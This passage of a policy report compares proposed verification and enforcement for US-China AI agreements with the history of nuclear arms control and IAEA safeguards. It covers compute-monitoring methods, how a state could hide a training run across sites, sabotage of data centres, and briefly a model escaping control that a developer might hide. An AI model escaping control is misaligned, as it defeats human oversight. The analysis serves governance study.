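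In early 1963 the two governments came closer to agreeing on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three visits a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that neither came from a seismologist. Every visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. Both countries moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

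Underground tests remained a problem for decades. In 1974 the superpowers agreed not to test anything above 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb, but then argued over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. American analysts had calibrated their estimates on tests in Nevada. The harder rock at the main Soviet site carried shock waves better, so the explosions there looked bigger than they were. In 1988 each side brought instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there, and the treaty came into force two years later with better rules for checking.

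A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996. It has a monitoring network of 337 facilities but has never come into force, because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. This supports the view in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, although technology has also limited what inspectors could do.

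### What the missile treaties counted

The arms treaties that followed limited things the other side could count. SALT I, in 1972, froze missile launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines. It did not limit warheads, which satellites could not see inside a missile, and both countries later put several warheads on each missile. The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide what the satellites were meant to count. SALT II set further limits in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it.

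Inspectors became part of these agreements with the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Satellite pictures would not have been enough, because the Votkinsk factory still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20.

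START, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules and required both to share data from their missile tests. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side up to 18 inspection visits a year. During some visits, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts removed its nose cone and covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

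Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names two main obstacles to extending it: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American worry that a force sized for Russia would be too small now that China is building up as well. It doubts that anyone can adapt a model designed for two superpowers to three nuclear peers.

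The leading powers accepted limits on themselves for more than fifty years, but the first came 26 years after Baruch's speech, when both arsenals were already enormous. An AI agreement that took as long would start in the 2050s.

### Why inspections can defeat a deal

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to limits between rivals. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually be able to do better by agreeing to build less. But each side has to see enough of the other's activities to catch cheating, and anything it sees may also help it in a crisis or a war. Often no level of openness would reassure one side and still be safe for the other.

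A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose a deal would save each side 10 units a year. A state that cheats gains 30 if nobody notices and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. Each inspection adds ten percentage points to the chance of catching it, so at four inspections a year the expected gain from cheating is no greater than the gain from complying. If each inspection exposes secrets worth 2 units to the inspected state, it loses 8 units from four inspections and the deal is still worth having. If each exposes secrets worth 3 units, it loses 12, which is more than the deal saves. The inspected state would then accept at most three inspections and the other would insist on four, even if both were negotiating in good faith.

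Coe and Vaynman test their argument on the arms competition between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after 1991, which by their count account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq's fear of exposure was reasonable, because the United States used the UN inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services and in December 1998 bombed sites belonging to some of them. The superpower treaties also fit the argument. Satellites made it possible to count launchers without sending anyone inside, and covers on the warheads limited what inspectors could learn on each visit.

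The problem is worse for some technologies than for others, and *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, identifies two properties that make the difference. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use. The harder this is, the closer inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. If it is deeply built in, a close look exposes much more than the thing being checked. A missile silo has no civilian use and is separate from everything else. A centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but most countries have none and the others have few, so inspectors can visit often without learning much about the wider economy.

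AI chips do badly on both counts. The same rack of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and it may sit in a building that also holds the data of banks, hospitals and the army. An agreement could reduce the difficulty by ignoring purpose and limiting only the amount of computing. Inspectors would then only have to determine whether someone was training a very large model, not whether the model was military.

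### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley works through a deal of this kind between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that would use more than a set amount of compute on chips covered by the deal. Declared runs could go ahead under monitoring, but undeclared runs of that size would be forbidden. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters would have to keep records that they could not alter unnoticed. A technical office run by both governments would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for controlled access to the site if it found a discrepancy.

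This is a much weaker bargain than a ceiling because nobody has to stop training, but it gives each side warning. Daley thinks it could appeal to two governments that expect to keep competing, doubt that a short lead would last, and want to avoid being surprised into an emergency mobilisation. He assumes these conditions for his analysis and does not claim they hold.

His main argument is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. If inspectors seek more certainty by asking for more detailed records of chip use, those records may reveal a laboratory's training methods, so the laboratory's government blurs them. Domestic opponents of the deal then use the resulting doubt to demand more inspections. Better AI analysis does not end the cycle, because a program that finds cheating in a year of power readings may also find trade secrets there. A government that agreed to share some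 data could later find that it had revealed far more than it intended.

Better inspection technology helps only if it improves detection more than it increases the secrets exposed. In the made-up inspections above, if better analysis doubles both the chance that each visit catches a cheat and the secrets each visit exposes, two visits can replace four, but the total exposure is still 12. The covers used under New START avoided this problem by hiding the design while leaving the count visible. Some cryptographic methods are meant to do the same for AI, by letting a chip prove how much computing it has done without revealing what it computed.

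But that proof is reliable only if the chip is. China would have to trust a reporting device inside hardware designed by an American company, or inspect the design for back doors, which the company would resist. Daley's cycle could therefore start again with the chip itself. His argument is still more a reasoned warning than a finding, since no two governments have tried to monitor each other's compute, and some links in the cycle may be weaker than he expects.

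### Ways to check compute use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that AI chips are being used as their owner declares, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers many of the same topics. The main proposals are at very different stages.

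| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Usable now, if the owner lets inspectors in |
| Chips prove their location by how fast they answer distant servers | Roughly where each chip is | Needs new or modified chips that resist tampering |
| Inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work | The records are genuine | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
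| Power meters and other sensors | Total use matches the records | Unsolved technical problems |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data traffic matches the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Security features inside chips | The most detailed record of use | Serious security problems; some chips might need replacing |
| Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews | Breaches of any kind | Usable now, but nobody knows how reliable they would be |
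| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Usable now, but hard for third parties to check |

Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most technical methods of verification needed years of research. They were still fairly hopeful, because inspectors with enough physical access could do without many of these methods. An agreement could let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but very slowly with anything outside. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to read any code. This approach is technically easier but politically harder, because the host has to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable buildings.

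Inspectors could also check how computing time was used. A data centre's owner would list everything its chips had done, inspectors would check parts of the list, and the owner would show that too few unlisted hours remained for a forbidden run. How hard this is depends on the size of the run the agreement forbids. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and runs them all year. Its owner would have to account for 876 million chip-hours.

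| Size of the hidden run | Chip-hours needed | Share of the site's year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.7 million | 0.08% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | 0.8% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 8% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 694 million | 79% |

Inspectors could rule out a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP at a site even if much of the site's computing time were unexplained. They would have to account for more than 99.9% of that time to rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. A cheat could also spread the work over several sites and take a little unexplained time from each. An agreement that limited only the largest runs would therefore be much easier to check than one with a low ceiling. Rules on small runs would depend more on limiting how chips connect, or on keeping most chips out of use.

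Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about what verification could eventually do. They describe six largely independent layers of checks, three technical and three based on people, and argue that a full version of any one layer could verify an agreement about thousands of chips running for months. They say they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they accept that a cheat could probably get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and many of the devices it describes do not exist yet.

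Using several layers helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. If each of the six independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it about 98% of the time. The three that rely on people, which are available soonest, would catch it about 88% of the time. But a government that can frighten engineers out of reporting a breach can also coach them for interviews, so those three layers may fail together, most likely in a country where the state already controls its laboratories tightly. Their combined chance of catching a violation would then be closer to 50%.

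Baker and colleagues also suggest that a severe shock could bring rivals together quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. Within a year, the superpowers had a hotline and a test ban. However, the ban did not cover the tests that needed inspectors, and the first limits on the arsenals took another nine years. A shock may make governments willing to sign an agreement, but they can only verify it with tools that already exist. Panda therefore wants technical work to start before an agreement looks likely. The joint measurements of 1988 are a good precedent because they settled a dispute that the two sides had failed to settle by argument.

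### Who would do the inspecting

In June 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University published a study by Andersson Sundén and colleagues of 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an international institution in 47% of cases, because hundreds of states can't easily inspect one another and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. These institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

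The study recommends a new international organisation for a worldwide AI treaty, continuous monitoring of chips and power supplies, and site visits as a backup. For a deal between only the United States and China, the same record suggests that the two countries should inspect each other instead. In the study's data, all ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar equipment were in two-party treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. Such promises would be useful for AI because each government will watch the other's data centres whether or not an agreement allows it.

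The data cover only treaties that states agreed to, so they show which inspections governments accepted but not which demands made other deals fail. The findings also came out of a two-day research event and do not address whether an AI treaty is politically achievable.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues list several ways in which AI would be harder to inspect. Inspectors at the existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspection rules for chemical weapons have hardly changed since 1997, but those for AI would need revision every 6 to 24 months. Perry World House thinks people overstate the problem of speed, since armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. That is a good point about military uses of AI, but it is less reassuring about limits on training, because a new training method can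 matter long before any army adopts it.

### Whether AI has parity or mutual vulnerability

By about 1970 either superpower could survive a first strike and still destroy the other. This made verification easier. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the outcome of a war, so each government could accept some doubt about the other's honesty. The limits did not have to be equal either. The 1972 freeze let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, because the United States had more bombers and was further ahead in fitting several warheads to a missile.

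Daley doubts that AI offers a comparable basis for restraint. If a lead of a few months could become permanent, for example because a model greatly speeds up work on its successor, one hidden training run might decide the competition. In the made-up example, if the gain from undetected cheating rises from 30 to 100, the number of inspections needed rises from four to eight. Even at the lower cost of 2 units each, eight inspections would cost more than the deal saves. The leading country would also have little reason to give warning of its progress, although the country behind would welcome the warning.

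However, followers have so far caught up quickly, so American leads are short and hard to turn into a lasting advantage. A secret lead is worth less if it soon disappears, so the copying that makes it difficult to deny AI to outsiders also strengthens the case for mutual warning. Nobody knows whether followers will keep catching up quickly as AI systems take over more of the research.

The two countries are vulnerable to some of the same threats, such as terrorists armed with AI or a system that escapes control. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials also see AI as a risk to the party's rule. These are good reasons to cooperate against accidents, but they do not discourage either side from racing the way the certainty of retaliation discouraged a nuclear attack. A government may accept some risk of disaster if it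 thinks losing the race would be worse.

States have sometimes agreed to unequal limits. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 gave Britain, the United States and Japan large warships in a ratio of 5:5:3. But Japan's navy resented its share, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. A freeze on AI at present levels would put China in a similar position, and China would have the same reason to object that the Soviet Union had in 1946. An equal ceiling on compute for both countries would restrict the United States more, since it has far more chips. An agreement might have to combine a slowdown that affects the United States first with some assurance that China would not remain behind for good.

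### What the United States and China have agreed so far

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls, which are the obvious thing for the United States to trade. After Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical, except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". The Americans also promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese promised it in November.

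According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would also compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping them under human judgement. Nothing on the agenda he described would limit what either country may train. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives 27 November as the agreed date for the next round, but it is unclear whether the round took place that day.

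Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. That would be extremely hard, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. The promise resembles one that Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

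Lonergan argues that none of this is arms control, because it does not change the balance of AI power and has no means of verification or enforcement. She treats the talks as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Such measures can still be useful. The hotline of 1963 limited no weapons, but leaders used it during later crises in the Middle East. SALT I came nine years after the hotline, so a measure of this kind is a poor guide to how soon limits might follow.

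The American government does not currently want such limits. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is close to the case in which Daley expects the country in the lead to refuse monitoring. China is more open to limits in its public statements. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, it promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

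Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes an analyst who thinks Trump has less room to deliver on his promises since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. A formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected the full test ban in 1999. Without a treaty, the two governments could try something smaller, such as adapting the 1988 experiment to AI by having each side measure one training run that the other has declared. This would show whether the methods work and how much sensitive information they reveal. The exchange on testing that Bessent described would be a natural place to propose it, although he did not mention such an experiment.

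## Enforcement triggers: from a breach to a response

Once monitoring produces evidence, somebody has to decide whether it amounts to a breach and what to do about it. Treaty drafters try to settle this in advance by defining an enforcement trigger, an act or finding that obliges or entitles others to respond. The NPT has had such triggers for more than fifty years, and they have worked slowly.

### How the nuclear chain is meant to work

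A non-nuclear-weapon state declares its nuclear material and sites to the IAEA, and inspectors check the declaration. The process usually ends there. In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and drew conclusions for 179 states, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

If inspectors find something the state can't explain, the agency's director general takes the matter to its 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board votes that the state is in non-compliance, Article XII.C of the agency's statute requires it to report the state to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can authorise force or order sanctions that bind every UN member, and each of its five permanent members, which are also the five recognised nuclear powers, has a veto.

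Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which follows the standard text, the Board can act if inspectors can't confirm that all the nuclear material is still in peaceful use. It doesn't have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. A state that withholds information from inspectors can therefore be in breach even if it has diverted no material.

The IAEA Board decides by vote, and its members are governments. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, in one experiment to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. Less than a year later, it found Iran in non-compliance. Iran's secret work was far more extensive, so treating the two states differently is defensible, but no written rule explains it. The IAEA statute also sets no deadline for reporting a state to the UN Security Council,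 and governments have used that freedom to bargain.

### Automatic triggers in American law

The US Congress tried to remove some of this discretion after India's 1974 test. The Symington amendment of 1976 cuts off most American aid to a country that supplies or receives enrichment equipment without full IAEA safeguards. The Glenn amendment of 1977 extends the cutoff to countries that supply or receive equipment to extract plutonium, and to non-nuclear-weapon states that explode a nuclear device. In 1994 Congress added bans on arms sales, government credit and many bank loans after such an explosion.

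India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998, and President Bill Clinton imposed US sanctions two days later. Pakistan tested on 28 May, and he sanctioned it two days later as well. No international body has imposed sanctions for a nuclear test that quickly. Clinton acted fast because a nuclear explosion is hard to deny and US law left him almost no choice.

The sanctions didn't last. In July Congress exempted food exports, in time for American farmers to sell wheat to Pakistan. It later let the president waive the rest, and George W. Bush did so on 22 September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Congress had already suspended the Symington amendment for Pakistan because of an earlier war in Afghanistan. An automatic trigger can make the first response quick, but the government that imposes the response can still withdraw it.

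### North Korea and Iran

The Security Council's sanctions on both countries came years after the first evidence of a breach.

| Step | North Korea | Iran, first round | Iran, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a breach | Summer 1992 | August 2002 | 2019 |
| Board finds non-compliance | April 1993 | September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
| Board reports it to the Council | April 1993 | February 2006 | 9 September 2026 |
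| UN sanctions begin | October 2006 | December 2006 | September 2025, by a separate route |

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but kept inspectors out until 1992. Within months, the inspectors' samples showed that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites that probably held waste from the extraction. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions, and the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider.

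North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal held up the plutonium work for eight years, which is more than the treaty's own procedure achieved. It collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January it announced that it was leaving the treaty with one day's notice, because it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again, and the Council did nothing. The first UN sanctions came in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

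In Iran's first round, the Board waited three years because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating and had got Iran to suspend enrichment. It voted once Iran had restarted part of the work. After the report to the Council in February 2006, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had followed voluntarily since 2003, according to the IAEA (2025). The referral therefore left inspectors with less information than before.

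The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the UN sanctions on Iran and contained an unusual trigger called snapback. If any party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously in breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, and so use its veto to ensure that sanctions returned rather than to block them as usual.

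On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), deals largely with old activities. Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a programme that ended in the early 2000s, and since 2019 it had failed to explain traces of the material or say where it was now. The Board put off reporting the finding to the Security Council to leave time for diplomacy.

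Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Neither had the UN Security Council's permission. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has since asked whether such resolutions serve as political cover for attacks, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. The timing gives other governments a reason to worry about what might follow an IAEA board vote, though it doesn't show that the finding caused the strikes, which Israel must have planned long before.

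Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on schedule a month later. Russia and China had no way to block this, but they call it legally invalid, and snapback could not make them apply the sanctions. In September 2026 they opposed a push to revive the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The United States is now working on a separate way to monitor the sanctions with other willing states, according to the news site Lebanon24.

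The inspectors had left by the end of June 2025. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a way for them to return, but Iran cancelled the agreement after the Board passed another resolution in November criticizing Iran (Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged nuclear sites again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

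On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Council, by 23 votes to 3. In a statement to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States called this a "mandatory action" that the Board had postponed for more than a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, since Russia and China voted against the report. When the Council met on 27 October, both countries voted against putting the subject on the agenda.

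By mid-November the agency had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said he could not tell where the material was or what had happened to it, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The missing stock includes about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap to move towards a weapon. Iran says inspectors may not enter the damaged sites until the war ends for good. A senior member of its parliament said on 23 November that a bill to leave the NPT was ready if the leadership wanted it (TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

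The strikes probably set back enrichment at Iran's known plants, but they also ended the inspections that had shown where the uranium was. If Iran builds a weapon in secret, the world may get less warning than it would have had in May 2025. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports Grossi's statement to the Council that remote monitoring had found no sign of rebuilding. Supporters of the strikes can point to that finding, but Grossi added that nothing replaces access.

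### Failures that led to stronger rules

India's 1974 nuclear test did not breach the NPT, which India had never joined. By calling the explosion peaceful, India could also claim to have kept its promise to Canada, which had supplied the reactor. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation. The supplier states then closed the loophole with guidelines, published in 1978, that require a buyer to promise not to use the goods in any nuclear explosive, whatever its stated purpose. Together with the two American amendments, the guidelines changed the rules substantially within four years.

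The next shock came from Iraq, where inspectors had regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings at the same site. After the 1991 war, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and they uncovered the programme. The suppliers began to insist on full safeguards in 1992. The IAEA also started to use environmental samples and satellite pictures from member governments, which helped it detect North Korea's violations.

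The Additional Protocol followed in 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can normally get access on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. But because the Protocol is voluntary, the states that most need watching can refuse it. Iran followed it from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes over its programme.

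Not every failure had this effect. North Korea's withdrawal exposed a gap in the NPT, and the members still haven't agreed on what a state owes them if it breaks the treaty and then leaves. Changing the withdrawal rule would need broad agreement among members that value their own right to leave. By contrast, a handful of suppliers could act after 1974 without asking India, and the Board could approve a protocol for willing states after 1991. A shock seems more likely to change the rules when a few governments can make the change alone and most of the burden falls on others.

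### What could count as an AI breach

An AI agreement would have to choose its own triggers. The four most obvious differ in how clear they are and in who would have to judge whether they had been met.

| Possible trigger | Clarity | Who would judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training run above a threshold | Clear on paper, hard to see from outside | Technical inspectors, from chip records and power use | They may find out only after the run has ended |
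| Missing chips | A count against a register | Inspectors, with little room for argument | Chips that were never registered can't go missing |
| Refused inspection | A dated event | Almost nobody has to interpret it | The host may have a fair reason, such as fear of spying |
| Dangerous incident | Depends on what counts as dangerous | At first the developer, which holds the records | Punishment gives developers a reason to hide incidents |

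Chips suit a counting rule better than plutonium does. In 2003 Japan reported that one of its plants was short of 206 kg of plutonium after 25 years of operation. The shortfall was about 25 significant quantities, but nobody treated it as a breach because most of it came from measurement errors and material stuck in waste. Japan later cut the figure to 59 kg. Chips don't evaporate or stick to pipes, but they can break, so owners would have to keep broken chips for inspectors to see.

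Refusal of an inspection is probably the best main trigger. Inspectors don't have to prove what the state was hiding, and a government that lets them in can clear itself within days. Refusals were eventually decisive in both nuclear cases. But a state can make a refusal sound reasonable, as Iran did by arguing that bombed buildings are unsafe and that inspections could help whoever bombed them. An AI agreement could address some of these objections in advance, for instance by setting how many inspections a country must accept each year and what inspectors may look at.

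A dangerous incident should probably trigger a duty to report it and admit inspectors, with penalties only for hiding it. If the incident itself counted as a breach, a company that noticed its model had escaped would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

### Detection goals and training runs

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if the material is still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium.

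A training run can be much shorter. The table assumes, as before, that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

A monthly inspection might catch a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a very large site just as it finished. It would be useless against a run on the same chips of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling Scher and colleagues propose. The time available to detect a run would also keep shrinking, because the compute needed for a given ability falls each year.

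A breach is harder to reverse once a training run has ended than once a state has diverted uranium. The state still has to make a weapon, and inspectors may be able to recover the material. Once a developer has finished training a model, it can copy the weights and hide them, and no inspector can confirm that it has deleted every copy. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would therefore have to detect a breach during the run, which would require continuous monitoring at large sites. The first response would also have to start within hours. In the case of Iran, just the step of passing a finding from the IAEA in Vienna to the UN Security Council in New York took 15 months.

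One way to respond quickly is to copy the snapback mechanism. If a state refused an inspection, chip suppliers would immediately stop deliveries and remote services until the inspection took place or the members voted to resume supplies. Such a penalty is mild, easy to reverse and hard to veto. It would work on countries that import their chips but have much less effect on China or the United States.

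### How the MIRI draft would respond

The earlier version of the MIRI draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the most detailed response provisions of any AI proposal discussed here. It presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without approval is aiming at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off.

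A member that suspects another of a breach sends it a notice. The accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If the explanation isn't good enough, a 15-member council can order an inspection by majority vote, and the host has to open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The process could take about a week, which is fast for diplomacy but longer than a three-day training run.

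The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats on the new council but no veto. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A state that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters before it left. On paper, at least, this would prevent a state from leaving with its capability intact, as North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

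Any member could take protective action without waiting for the council if it had credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the target had joined the treaty. Outside emergencies, it would try sanctions first. A member that attacked would have to announce the purpose of the attack and what would end it. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

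The clause permitting attacks is the weakest part of the draft. The attacker judges the evidence, and a later finding that the attacker was wrong can't undo a bombing. A government could also use the clause as a pretext, even though the draft forbids this. The legal basis is doubtful too. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and it prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. States that never joined would keep all their rights. Iran's case also suggests a practical objection, since an attack can end the monitoring that everyone else relies on.

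The drafters argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, so a limited war is the lesser evil. Anyone who accepts that premise will think it reckless to wait for a vote. But governments that doubted the premise would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that allowed attacks on their own data centres. And because a strike on the United States or China would risk nuclear war, the clause would in practice be a threat against weaker states.

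Enforcement against the two leaders also depends on who decides whether they have breached the agreement. The later draft by Scher and colleagues starts with a council of the United States and China. If that council could act only when both agreed, the accused could again veto any finding against itself. The 15-member version avoids this but has a smaller flaw. Ten members must be present for a vote, so six could prevent it by staying away.

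### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a response that needs no treaty, called mutual assured AI malfunction after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They could start with covert hacking that spoils a training run, move on to attacks on power supplies or cooling, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Each state knows this and so doesn't try. The paper argues that this is already roughly how things stand, because data centres are large and fragile. It recommends that governments make the situation more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, keeping data centres away from cities and giving rivals some view of what goes on inside them.

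It is hard to decide what should trigger a response to a breach of an AI agreement. Everybody can tell when a nuclear missile has landed, but a bid for dominance through AI looks much like ordinary business until it is well advanced. A government that waits for proof may respond too late, but attacking too early would mean attacking a cloud company. Two governments that interpret the same training run differently could end up in a war that neither wanted.

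Sabotage also does limited damage to a project that consists largely of knowledge. The Stuxnet computer worm broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to secret enrichment. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues from Iraqi sources that the attack made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb. A threatened AI developer could likewise disperse its chips, move its data centre underground and keep copies of its model weights elsewhere.

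The proposal's defenders can reply that rivals will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes about it, so it is better to discuss the rules openly. That seems right, and fear of sabotage might make a government prefer inspections. But then most of the restraint would come from the inspections. An agreed trigger, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, would specify what could prompt sabotage, which the proposal leaves undefined.

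### Whether the incidents of 2026 were a shock

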